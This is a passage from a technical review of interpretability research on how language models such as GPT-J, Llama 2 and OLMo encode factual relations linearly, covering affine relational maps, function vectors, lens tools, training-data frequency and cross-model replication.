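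The two scores diverge because edits stop working at lower layers than predictions do. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this partly to what they call leakage, in which later tokens have already copied information about the original subject before the edited layer. Replacing Davis's whole state with Stevens's stops working at similar layers, so the decline seems to come from changing only one state at one layer rather than from a fault in the map.

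### The drop in later layers

Predictions also fail in later layers, such as after layer 17 for an athlete's sport. Hernandez and colleagues suggest a "mode switch", in which GPT-J replaces facts about the subject with information about the next word. Their main evidence is that the failure disappears in prompts such as "LeBron James basketball", where the sport immediately follows the name.

That result would also occur without a mode switch. In such a prompt, the name's last token is also the last token before the answer, so $s$ and $o$ are states of the same token. Taking $s$ from a higher layer leaves fewer layers for the map to approximate. After the final layer, $s$ and $o$ are identical, so predicting $o$ from $s$ is trivial.

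Leakage may also explain the results on ordinary prompts. Suppose attention has copied Messi's sport to the end of the prompt by layer 17. Changing the state at "Messi" then has little effect on the answer, so the Jacobian is close to zero. The map returns nearly the same vector for every athlete, even if Messi's state still contains his sport. The Jacobian measures only how much the rest of the computation depends on the state, so it can miss much of the information the state contains.

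Some evidence favours this second account. Geva and colleagues found that GPT-J's state for Joe Montana still decoded to words about football at layer 22. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments with trained linear readouts and more data for each relation. In all three models tested, answers were easiest to decode at about 75 per cent of the model's depth, which would be layer 21 in GPT-J, and only slightly harder to decode at the final layer. The study did not test GPT-J, so the question remains open for that model. Training a readout on GPT-J's upper layers would test it directly.

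### Reading an answer the model does not give

Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps to build the attribute lens, a tool for inspecting hidden states. It applies a relation's map to any hidden state $h$ and decodes the result, $D(\mathrm{LRE}(h))$. While GPT-J processes "Bill Bradley was a", the lens for sports shows basketball and the lens for universities shows Princeton. Both fit Bradley, who played basketball and studied at Princeton before becoming a senator. The logit lens, applied to the same states, shows only next-word predictions.

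Hernandez and colleagues used the lens to look for facts that GPT-J fails to state. One kind of prompt contains two statements that the capital of England is Oslo, followed by the start of a third. The other contains one such statement and an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J would have given the right answer without these distractions. They ran 11,891 prompts of each kind and applied the lens to the last mention of the subject.

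| Distraction | Source of the answer | True answer ranked first | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens's lead in ranking the true answer first is partly built in, because Hernandez and colleagues designed the prompts to make GPT-J answer wrongly. The true answer often ranks just below the false one in the output. The lens still has a clear advantage when the top three answers are counted. After a repeated falsehood, its top three include the true answer 71 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for the output. The advantage is larger for the instruction.

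The lens does about as well here as the maps do on prompts without false statements, where their mean faithfulness is 0.59. The false statements seem to leave GPT-J's state for "England" largely intact and to affect the answer elsewhere, probably at the end of the prompt. The map itself applies the capital relation, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-J works out "London" and then suppresses it. GPT-J may never compute the capital when copying the previous sentence is enough.

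Using the lens to detect falsehoods would be difficult. It would require knowing which relation a sentence expresses and having a good map for that relation. Even then, the lens would raise many false alarms, because the maps' predictions differ from GPT-J's answers on about 41 per cent of the questions that GPT-J answers correctly, averaged over relations.

### Directions for concepts

Chanin and colleagues used the inverted map to find a direction for each possible answer, such as "located in France". They estimated a map for the relation from 20 examples, inverted it at rank 192, and applied the inverse to the object states for France:

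$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \mathbb{E}\big[W^\dagger(o - b)\big]$$

They scaled the result to length 1 and called it a linear relational concept. To predict a city's country, they chose the concept whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's state. To edit the state for Paris, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany.

They changed the original maps in two ways. They averaged the object's state over all its tokens instead of using only the first, to distinguish objects that start with the same token, such as Bill Gates and Bill Clinton. They also took the object's state from an intermediate layer, such as layer 20 in GPT-J, instead of the last one. They compared the directions with those of a support vector machine, a standard trained linear classifier, and with the average state of the subjects that share an object.

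| Method | GPT-J accuracy | GPT-J causality | Llama 2 7B accuracy | Llama 2 7B causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted map | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Inverted map, first token and final layer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average subject state | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

These scores are not comparable with those of Hernandez and colleagues. The classifier only has to choose among the objects of one relation, not 50,000 tokens. Chanin and colleagues also had to leave out capitals and other one-to-one relations, because every object needs at least one training subject and a different test subject. They count an edit as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. They also change the subject's state at every layer, which prevents leakage.

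On GPT-J, the inverted map's advantage in editing is more reliable than its advantage in accuracy. Chanin and colleagues compared it with the support vector machine on five different splits of the data into training and test sets. The inverted map's edits were significantly better in all five, but its accuracy was significantly better in one, significantly worse in another, and not clearly different in the other three. On Llama 2 7B, it was significantly better on both measures in all five.

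Handling objects longer than one token could hardly help on GPT-J, because fewer than 50 of the roughly 2,150 objects in its test set were that long. On both models, directions from earlier layers worked better for editing and those from later layers worked better for classification, similar to the conflict between causality and faithfulness.

When Chanin and colleagues estimated the map on Llama 2 7B from a single example, accuracy was 0.31 if the example had the same object as the direction, such as a French city for the direction of France, and 0.69 if it had a different object. This puzzled them, because they had expected the same object to work best. They suspect that different objects have a regularising effect.

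The formula suggests a more specific reason. With Paris as the only example, the constant is $b = o_{\text{Paris}} - Ws_{\text{Paris}}$. If the direction for France also comes from Paris, then

$$W^\dagger(o_{\text{Paris}} - b) = W^\dagger W s_{\text{Paris}}$$

The object cancels out, and what remains is Paris's own state, limited to the directions that the low-rank inverse keeps. Much of that state would be common to all cities. With Berlin as the example, the result is instead

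$$W^\dagger(o_{\text{Paris}} - o_{\text{Berlin}}) + W^\dagger W s_{\text{Berlin}}$$

The first term contains the difference between France and Germany, which is what a classifier needs to tell French cities from German ones.

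## Why the map fits some relations and fails on others

An affine map reproduces 98 per cent of GPT-J's answers about comparative adjectives but only 6 per cent of its answers about companies' chief executives, even though GPT-J gets all of these answers right. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model decodes some relations almost linearly and others in a more complicated way. Later studies have looked for what separates the two kinds of relation, and some of their results suggest that a low score may come from the way researchers estimate the map, not from the model.

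### Relations with many possible answers

On GPT-J, the linear map fits worst when the objects of a relation are names of people or companies. For the relation between a company and its chief executive, none of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched the model's answer more than 6 per cent of the time, whatever the layer or the choice of examples. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for GPT-J to encode linearly at a single layer, so that it has to compute the answer over several layers.

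The table groups their 46 relations by the number of distinct objects in the dataset.

| Distinct objects | Relations | Mean faithfulness | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 0.76 | 0.56 (landmark to continent) | 0.98 (occupation to gender) |
| 14 to 32 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.31 (product to company) | 0.92 (country to largest city) |
| 44 to 100 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.15 (Pokémon to its evolution) | 0.98 (adjective to comparative) |
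| 163 to 968 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.06 (company to chief executive) | 0.21 (company to headquarters) |

Relations with at most ten objects score well and those with more than 160 score badly, which fits the suggestion, although guessing also helps when there are only two possible answers. Between these extremes, the number of objects hardly matters. Among the relations with 44 to 100 objects, the four between words (antonyms, comparatives, superlatives and past tenses) average 0.89, while the other six average 0.36. The relation between a task and its tool has 51 objects, slightly fewer than the 57 for comparatives, but scores only 0.29.

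It is also unclear why a large number of possible answers should rule out a linear map. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes one-layer transformers that memorised random facts about 4,096 subjects, using up to 16 relations. Each relation paired every subject with a different object from a pool of 4,096. Vectors of 128 numbers were enough for perfect recall. A linear readout for each relation recovered almost every object from the subject's vector, even for subjects left out of the fitting. The models stored each subject as roughly a sum of parts, one per relation, and the perceptron selected the part for the relation in the prompt. So the 968 fathers in the GPT-J dataset are not obviously too many for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

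In a control experiment, the researchers froze the subjects' vectors at random values and trained only the rest of the model. It could still reach perfect recall, although with 16 relations it needed vectors of 512 numbers. Linear readouts from the subjects' vectors did no better than chance, because the weights stored all the facts. Two models can therefore answer the same questions equally well even if only one has linear structure in its subject vectors. GPT-J may use something like each method for different relations, but experiments with random facts and one layer cannot show which it uses for chief executives.

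### How often the training data mentions a fact

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), Merullo, Smith and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied 25 of the factual relations in GPT-J, OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, which all have public training data. They left out the relation between landmarks and their continents because 74 per cent of the answers are Antarctica.

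For each fact, the researchers counted how often the subject and object appeared together, and used this to estimate how often the fact appears in the training data. For the OLMo models, they searched about two trillion tokens, counting joint appearances within the sequences used in training. For GPT-J, they used an existing index of the Pile, which counts joint appearances within whole documents.

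"On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models" measures linearity by causality, which is how often an edit computed from the map changes the model's answer to the intended one. It does not use faithfulness, the rate at which the map's answers match the model's, because a partly trained model that gives the same answer to everything would make any map look faithful. Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared together in the pretraining data, compared with 0.66 for appearances of the subject and 0.59 for appearances of the object. Average causality was above 0.9 for relations whose pairs had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also had good maps, so frequent repetition does not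 seem necessary.

The thresholds for the OLMo models held at eight points in training, from 41 billion to two trillion tokens. If a relation's facts had already appeared often enough, its map worked even early in training. This makes it less likely that linearity simply reflects a model's general competence.

Frequency and knowledge are still hard to separate. Models know common facts better, and by the end of training the accuracy and causality of a relation differed by only 11 percentage points on average. The clearest exception was the constellation a star belongs to. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84 per cent of the time, but edits succeeded in only 44 per cent of cases. The stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, which fits the frequency account. The result also shows that a model can recall rare facts without a good map. Some evidence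 suggests that linear structure can also precede reliable recall. At one point in training, edits to a food's country of origin succeeded 65 per cent of the time, while accuracy was only 42 per cent.

Merullo and colleagues also used the maps' scores to estimate how often terms occur in a model's training data. They fitted a regression using OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J. Its estimate of how often an object occurs in the Pile was within a factor of ten 65 per cent of the time. A regression that used only the model's probabilities and accuracy was that close 42 per cent of the time, and always predicting the average was that close 31 per cent of the time.

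Estimates of joint appearances were less convincing. On GPT-J, they were within a factor of ten 76 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for guessing the average. When the researchers fitted the regression on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, the figures were 68 and 67 per cent. Predictions for single facts could be erratic. The regression estimated that Princess Diana's name occurs 5,826 times in the Pile based on the fact that she is Prince William's mother, but 131 times based on the fact that she is Prince Harry's. The true count is 27,094.

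Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link on OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the number of documents that mention both subject and object, and of 0.57 with the number that mention the object at all. They used faithfulness instead of causality and a somewhat different set of relations. Either difference could explain why the object's frequency had the higher correlation. The object's frequency may also partly reflect the number of possible answers, since relations with few possible objects, such as continents or languages, tend to have common words as answers.

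### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues propose that a map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's state before the prompt mentions any relation. A text about France is likely to mention Paris, for example, while a text about an actor may never mention his father. They built an "entity lens" to measure this on OLMo-3-7B.

For countries, they ran the model on neutral prompts such as "Spain is known for" and used the Jacobian from the country's state at layer 17 to the model's output. To examine France, they took the difference between its state $s$ and the state $s_i$ of each reference country, multiplied it by that country's Jacobian $J_i$, and averaged the results:

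$$\mathrm{EL}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i(s-s_i)$$

Decoding this vector ranks every token in the vocabulary. The formula is almost the same as a relational map's, but it has no constant term, and the prompt does not specify a relation.

Each relation's score measures how highly the lens ranks the answers that the model gives when asked about that relation. The score is minus the median base-10 logarithm of the ranks, so a median rank of 10 gives −1 and a median rank of 1,000 gives −3. Across the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

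The correlation did not come from a few easy relations. It rose slightly, to 0.76, after controlling for the number of subjects per object, and to 0.78 after also controlling for how probable the answers are in general. Eleven of the relations concern people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 whichever type of subject was left out.

The lens predicted faithfulness poorly for relations with very few or very many possible answers. The table lists the largest errors in each direction, excluding two relations about years that needed separate scoring.

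| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness | Difference from prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name to gender | 9.5 | 0.53 | +0.29 |
| Person to university | 1.3 | 0.59 | +0.26 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 0.92 | +0.24 |
| Company to chief executive | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.26 |
| Person to mother | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.30 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 0.07 | −0.38 |

A map can score well on continents because there are only a handful to choose from, even if nobody would describe a landmark mainly by its continent. The same applies to universities despite their many names, because the model's first token is usually "University". The maps for parents and chief executives have hundreds of possible answers and score close to zero regardless of what the lens predicts. The number of answers therefore matters when it is very small or very large, as it does on GPT-J, and prominence matters more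 in between.

The lens and the map both use averaged Jacobians. If averaging Jacobians works badly for people's names, both will fail on those names, and their scores will correlate whether or not prominence is the cause. Rohweder and colleagues therefore also measured prominence without Jacobians. They had the model generate 90 tokens after "is best known for" and 90 after "Here are some facts about", and checked whether the text mentioned the right object. The text mentioned the right country for 96 per cent of cities, the right capital for 29 per cent of countries, and the right father for 11 per cent of people.

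Across the 14 relations they tested, this measure had a correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens put the right object in its top five. In their published figures, prominence in the generated text also has a rank correlation of about 0.70 with the faithfulness of the maps. This second correlation is better evidence for the proposal than the lens results alone, though it comes from only 14 relations. Capitals remain unexplained, because their maps have a faithfulness of 0.88 despite their modest prominence.

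The maps' errors on less familiar countries also fit the proposal. They returned Paris as the capital of Ivory Coast and Morocco, Geneva as the capital of Switzerland, and the country's own name for Kazakhstan and Vietnam. Each output is a prominent association of the country but not its capital.

The evidence is weaker for individual facts. If prominence determines whether a map works, the map should do best on the people or countries whose answers the lens ranks highest. Within a relation, however, the typical correlation was only 0.24, and for universities it was −0.40. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to ambiguous names. Given the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens ranked the beginning of "whistleblower" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen handles such cases. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it returned words about machining, where CNC stands for computerised numerical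 control. These examples suggest that scores on people and stars may also be low because the state at the end of the name represents something other than the intended subject.

On GPT-J, the correlation between the entity lens score and faithfulness was only 0.43, the lowest of the seven models tested. Applying the logit lens to the subject's state predicted faithfulness about as well, with a correlation of 0.47. This still fits the idea that prominent answers are easier to decode linearly, but the entity lens has no advantage over the logit lens on GPT-J, where Hernandez and colleagues found most of their maps.

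### Whether a map is specific to its relation

Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property and not one particular relation. They tested maps across relations, mostly on GPT-J. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on another. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a personal characteristic overlapped. In a larger set of 79 relations, maps also overlapped when their relations shared a property such as country.

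This would explain why the maps compress so well. The 47 maps need about 788 million numbers when stored separately, but compressed versions with fewer than a million predicted the right objects better than maps estimated from Jacobians. It would also partly explain why faithfulness varies across relations, since many subjects share a country or a gender, but no broad property of a person determines their father's name.

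However, maps can also overlap because they return the same common answer, which weakens this evidence. A map that returned "man" for every subject would do fairly well on several gender relations without using any information about the subject. Christ and colleagues compared their compressed maps with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, using subjects left out of training. The maps did worse than the baseline on 13 of the original 47 relations. Over the larger set, the maps averaged 0.42 and the baseline averaged 0.30.

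Rohweder and colleagues provide evidence that is harder to explain by common answers. They kept a map's constant but replaced its subject-dependent part with the output of an entity lens that did not subtract the reference subjects. The modified map gave the right sport for 21 of 24 athletes and the right position for 18, compared with 22 and 19 for the original map. When they used the lens output for a different subject, the numbers fell to 3 and 6, so the replacement carried information about the individual athlete.

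The replacement worked less well on countries. It gave 7 correct capitals out of 22 and 4 correct largest cities, while the original map gave 12 of each. A subject-dependent part taken from prompts about currency gave 6 correct capitals and 5 correct largest cities. The matrix for a relation therefore seems to be partly a general readout of facts about a type of subject, but for capitals and largest cities the wording of the prompt also contributes.

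### A non-linear model or a weak estimator

A relation may score low even when a good linear map exists, because eight Jacobians can give a poor estimate of it. In one dimension, suppose a model computes $F(s)=\tanh(5s)$, which rises steeply around zero and is almost flat by the time $s$ reaches −1 or 1. Two subjects at −1 and 1 have outputs of −0.9999 and 0.9999. The slope at both points is only about 0.0009, and the estimated constant is 0, so the Jacobian-based map returns almost zero for both subjects. Scaling the slope by 2.25 would hardly help, because it needs a factor of about 1,100. Yet a regression would find the straight line $o=s$, which fits both outputs almost perfectly.

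The Jacobian correctly shows that a small change to either subject would barely alter the output, and the regression correctly shows that the output can be read linearly from the subject. But the regression line does not describe the function between the two subjects, where the output jumps. A milder flattening of the output near each subject might also be why the maps for GPT-J underestimate the slope. Layer normalisation alone does not explain the underestimate.

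*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* used trained probes on real models to look for linear structure that the Jacobian method had missed. The facts covered people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation, the researchers trained an affine map of rank 512 from the subject's state to the decoder's stored vector for the first token of the correct answer. They trained on 80 per cent of the subjects and tested on the rest, in five models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters.

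The probes were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right token comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on. At the best layer, the average was 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. In a separate test on Wikipedia facts that three of the models knew, the right token came first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right 14 to 18 per cent of the time.

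These results show that trained probes can find linear information on a large scale, but they don't show that the hardest relations are linear. The relations for people include occupation and birthplace, for which the Jacobian method already had some success. A category average could also hide a failure on one relation. None of the five models was GPT-J. The probes were also trained on the correct answers, so they may combine information in a way that the model never does. The paper describes its evidence from real models as correlational.

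Valer and colleagues also report linear structure in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B that a Jacobian-based map missed. They trained a probe on the model's state for a sentence alone to predict the probabilities the model gives when the prompt also includes a question about the sentence, such as what tense it is in. This is stricter than matching the top answer, because the probe must also match how probable the model makes each answer. For tense, the average divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities was about 0.02 on Llama and 0.23 on Gemma, where zero is a perfect match. Llama often gave wrong answers about whether a statement was subjective, but the probe could approximately recover those answers from the middle layers.

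Each of these questions has only a few possible answers, so the success says little about fathers or chief executives. A probe can also succeed trivially if the model always gives the same answer. To detect this, Valer and colleagues calculate a collapse score:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = 1 - H(\bar p) + \overline{H(p)}$$

$H$ is the entropy of a set of probabilities, scaled from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for complete uncertainty. A bar means an average over all the sentences. If a model always answers "yes" with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the score is 1. If it answers "yes" to half the sentences and "no" to the rest, always with certainty, the average probabilities are evenly split, so $H(\bar p)$ is 1 and the score is 0. A similar check would also expose relations such as universities.

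Linearity might also be an accident of how a particular network represents information. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) compares models that agree on the probability of every text. Under suitable conditions, a relation is linear either in all of these models or in none of them, so its linearity would depend on what the models have learned to predict. However, the paper's definition of linearity requires an exact match and concerns states after the final layer, whereas the maps for GPT-J are approximate and start from layer 11 or below. Two models with the same outputs could still differ at those layers.

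### What would separate the explanations

To remove the effect of the number of answers, researchers could compare the scores each map gives, for each subject, to the right answer and four wrong ones drawn at random from the same relation. If the map for fathers chose correctly about 20 per cent of the time, it would contain no usable information about them. If it chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, its low faithfulness would mostly reflect the difficulty of picking one token out of 50,000. This test needs no new maps or models, so it would take little compute to run on GPT-J.

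Separating the effects of frequency and prominence would require control over the training data. Researchers could continue training an open model on invented facts, with the same number of objects in every relation, and randomly choose how often to repeat each relation's facts. They could also vary how often a subject appears without its object while keeping the number of joint appearances fixed. The map should get worse as the subject appears alone more often if its quality depends on prominence, but should stay equally good if only repetition matters. There is a slight hint of a prominence effect in OLMo's data, where faithfulness had a correlation of 0.55 with the share of a subject's documents that also mention the object, compared with 0.46 for the number of joint appearances.

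The estimator needs a direct test on the relations where it fails. Researchers could train a probe to predict people's fathers from the same layer as the Jacobian-based map, train a control probe on shuffled pairs of people and fathers, and use the first probe to edit the subject's state. If the probe predicted fathers for people it wasn't trained on and its edits changed the model's answers, the problem would lie with the Jacobian estimate. If it predicted them but the edits had no effect, the information would be present at that layer, but the model would not be using it there. If the probe couldn't predict them, the result would be harder to interpret on GPT-J, which gives the correct father for too few people to train a large matrix well. LLaMA-13B gives the correct father for about 675 people, more than three times as many, so it would be a better model for this test.

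## Checking the findings on other models

Most of the detailed numbers on function vectors and affine maps come from GPT-J, and any of them could be specific to that model's training, design or tokeniser. Hendel and colleagues reduced this risk by testing seven models from the start. The other two groups repeated their main tests on a few more models, and later researchers refitted the maps on newer ones.

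### Function vectors in GPT-NeoX and Llama 2

Todd and colleagues ranked the heads and extracted vectors again on GPT-NeoX-20B and three sizes of Llama 2. The table shows average accuracy on the six main tasks for GPT-J and two of these models.

| Model | Heads summed | Layer | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 of 448 | 9 of 28 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
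| GPT-NeoX-20B | 50 of 2,816 | 15 of 44 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 100 of 5,120 | 26 of 80 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The results on GPT-NeoX match those on GPT-J almost exactly, but the two models have nearly the same design and training data, so this is a weak check. Llama 2 is a better check because it comes from a different developer and its attention heads act before the perceptron in each layer instead of alongside it. The vectors work better on Llama 2 70B, where zero-shot accuracy with the vector on the 34 other tasks was 74.2 per cent, compared with 46.1 per cent on GPT-J. Each score covers only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples. A stronger model usually gets more of the hard queries right, so an easier test is unlikely to explain the difference.

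Todd and colleagues used ten heads for GPT-J, 20 for Llama 2 7B, 50 for the 13B version and 100 for the 70B version. That is about 2 or 3 per cent of the heads in every model, but a sum of 100 heads is a less compact mechanism than a sum of ten. The most influential head also has less effect in larger models, raising the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B.

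The vector also loses its effect in later layers of Llama 2, at a similar relative depth to GPT-J. The drop occurs around layers 20 to 25 of 40 in the 13B version and layer 48 of 80 in the 70B version. Todd and colleagues describe it as sharpest in the largest models. This may be partly because the vector produces higher accuracy in those models before the drop.

When Todd and colleagues added the vector in later layers, GPT-J's performance dropped little on tasks where the model has to pick an item from the prompt, but GPT-J is the exception. Llama 2 13B did worse on these tasks when the vector was added in later layers, and Llama 2 70B often showed a sharp drop around layer 48. If they had started with Llama 2, their argument that later layers must process the vector would have seemed to apply to more tasks.

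Some of GPT-J's weak results also improve with a larger model. Todd and colleagues compared the extracted vector with a ten-example prompt in tests where the model applies an operation to the last item of a list. The table gives both scores, with the vector first.

| Operation on the last item | GPT-J | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the past tense | 0.18 / 0.89 | 0.22 / 0.96 | 0.93 / 0.98 |
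| Capitalise the word | 0.64 / 0.91 | 0.63 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Give the plural | 0.28 / 0.90 | 0.43 / 0.89 | 0.69 / 0.98 |
| Give the antonym | 0.02 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.43 / 0.67 |
| Translate into French | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.32 / 0.75 | 0.13 / 0.84 |

For the past tense, the vector captures about a fifth of what GPT-J can do with examples and almost all of what Llama 2 70B can. So GPT-J's low score doesn't show that one vector is too small to hold both "last item" and "past tense".

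For French, by contrast, Llama 2 70B translates well from examples but scores only 0.13 with the function vector. The shared ranking of heads may be the cause, as it was for translation in Pham and colleagues' instruction experiments. Todd and colleagues could test this by choosing the heads for Llama 2 70B using translation tasks alone.

The argument from cycles also holds for Llama 2, where vectors for "next item" and "previous item" raised accuracy in all three model sizes. But Todd and colleagues used only GPT-J to compare function vectors with layer averages and to try the vectors in 20 other templates and in ordinary sentences. Later studies of prompt format used other models but ran different tests, so no study covered here directly repeats these experiments.

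### Relation scores on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B

Hernandez and colleagues estimated affine maps for the same relations in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and compared the rankings of the relations by faithfulness across these two models and GPT-J. The rank correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B.

If GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B had in common only what each shares with GPT-J, their correlation would be about 0.85 × 0.71, or 0.60, which is close to the third figure. GPT-J is therefore intermediate between the other two, and results from GPT-2 XL alone would have predicted LLaMA's less well than results from GPT-J do. This may be because GPT-J resembles each of them in a different way. Its tokeniser produces the same number of distinct first tokens as GPT-2 XL's on every relation for which Hernandez and colleagues list the counts,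 but its size and factual recall are closer to LLaMA's.

These correlations compare only the order of the relations, so they would be just as high if every map on LLaMA worked half as well as on GPT-J. The test facts also differ between models, because Hernandez and colleagues test each map only on facts the model can recall. For instance, they test the map from people to occupations on about 42 facts for GPT-2 XL, 132 for GPT-J and 404 for LLaMA-13B. A relation can therefore move up or down the ranking because a model recalls facts about more obscure people, even if it decodes facts about well-known people in the same way.

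The correlation across relations between faithfulness (prediction) and causality (editing) is more stable, at 0.85 on GPT-2 XL, 0.84 on GPT-J and 0.83 on LLaMA-13B.

### Years that all begin with the same token

LLaMA's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, which makes the two relations about presidents and years meaningless under first-token scoring. All 15 birth years in the dataset start with the token "1", including Abraham Lincoln's (1809) and John F. Kennedy's (1917), so a map that returned "1" for every president would count as perfectly faithful. The editing test is uninformative too, because changing Lincoln's birth year to Kennedy's leaves the first token unchanged.

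Election years are hardly better, with two possible first tokens on LLaMA compared with 14 on GPT-J. GPT-2 XL was too inaccurate on the birth-year questions to test, so only GPT-J, of the three models, has a usable score for that relation.

Scoring the whole year would be fairer, but a researcher would have to estimate a separate map for each digit, with the earlier digits already in the prompt. This is because a map approximates the hidden state that predicts the next token, and that state might not contain the later digits.

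Such errors can distort conclusions about many relations at once. Rohweder and colleagues calculated that the false perfect scores for years on OLMo-3-7B would have lowered their main correlation across 28 relations from 0.74 to 0.42 if left uncorrected.

### OLMo-3-7B and six more models

Rohweder and colleagues found the same relations at the extremes on OLMo-3-7B as Hernandez and colleagues had on GPT-J. The map for capitals agreed with the model 87.5 per cent of the time and the map for fathers 7.5 per cent. The capitals figure rests on very little data, because the dataset has only 24 countries. Eight served as examples in the prompt and another eight were used to compute the map. Rohweder and colleagues scored all 24, so only a third of the scored countries were new.

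Between the extremes, many relations score quite differently on the two models.

| Relation | Faithfulness on GPT-J | Faithfulness on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Country to largest city | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| City to country | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Landmark to country | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Company to headquarters | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| First name to gender | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Country to currency | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Person to mother | 0.14 | 0.07 |
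| Company to chief executive | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Over all 28 relations, the published scores for OLMo and GPT-J have a rank correlation of about 0.78, slightly higher than the one between GPT-J and LLaMA-13B. The average score is 0.66 on OLMo and 0.52 on GPT-J, but this doesn't show that OLMo is more linear, because the two sets of scores were produced differently. Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and β for each relation to give the highest faithfulness, using the same subjects they then scored. Hernandez and colleagues did not choose their settings to maximise faithfulness. For cities and countries, they used layer 2 of GPT-J, where the model has had few layers in which to add facts about the city, so GPT-J's score of 0.44 may be due more to the choice of layer than to the model.

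Even with settings chosen to favour the maps, those for parents and chief executives scored below 0.1 on OLMo, so the Jacobian method's difficulty with these relations is not specific to GPT-J.

Rohweder and colleagues also fitted maps on GPT-J, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3 8B, Qwen3.8 27B and Pythia 6.9B. For these six models, they published only how well other readouts, including their entity lens, predict the maps' faithfulness. We therefore can't tell from their results whether maps for fathers also fail on Gemma, for example.

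An explanation that fits one model can transfer poorly to another. The correlation between the logit lens score and faithfulness was 0.79 on Qwen3 8B, 0.47 on GPT-J and −0.20 on Pythia 6.9B. GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, yet someone who had seen only the GPT-J result would have expected a positive correlation on Pythia.

Small details of the prompt can matter as much as the model. On Qwen3 8B, the entity lens correlated only 0.34 with faithfulness when the neutral prompt began with the subject's name. Adding a line break before the name raised the correlation to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues had noticed that hidden states at the first position were unusually large, and the line break moved the name out of that position. They also added the line break for GPT-J, Pythia and the larger Qwen model. A researcher who copied the OLMo prompt unchanged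 could have concluded that Qwen worked differently.

### Mamba and models that see images

All the models so far are transformers that process only text. Mamba has no attention heads, so the method of Todd and colleagues won't work on it without changes. The Jacobian method needs only a model whose output changes smoothly with its hidden states. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* used the relations from Hernandez and colleagues to examine how linear Mamba-2.8b is, and concluded that it recalls facts in much the same way as a transformer of similar size.

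*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* tests OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which process images as well as text. A prompt contains four pictures, each with a question and answer naming two objects. If the second object is always above the first, the model should name whatever is above a given object in a fifth picture. The uninformative prompts use above, below, left and right once each, so the examples show no consistent relation. The researchers rank the attention heads much as Todd and colleagues did, but choose a separate set for each relation.

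They report that the resulting vectors improve zero-shot accuracy. However, at least on the artificial pictures, the models show little ability that a vector could capture. Each picture contains six objects, so a random guess among the five other than the query would be right 20 per cent of the time. With four examples, Qwen3-VL scored 26.8 per cent and OpenFlamingo 9.7 per cent. Todd and colleagues ranked heads only on tasks where the model beat a simple baseline, which OpenFlamingo probably would not have done here. Photographs of actions such as riding or carrying are a better test, since Qwen3-VL's accuracy on them rose from 39.9 per cent with no examples to 57.7 per cent with four.

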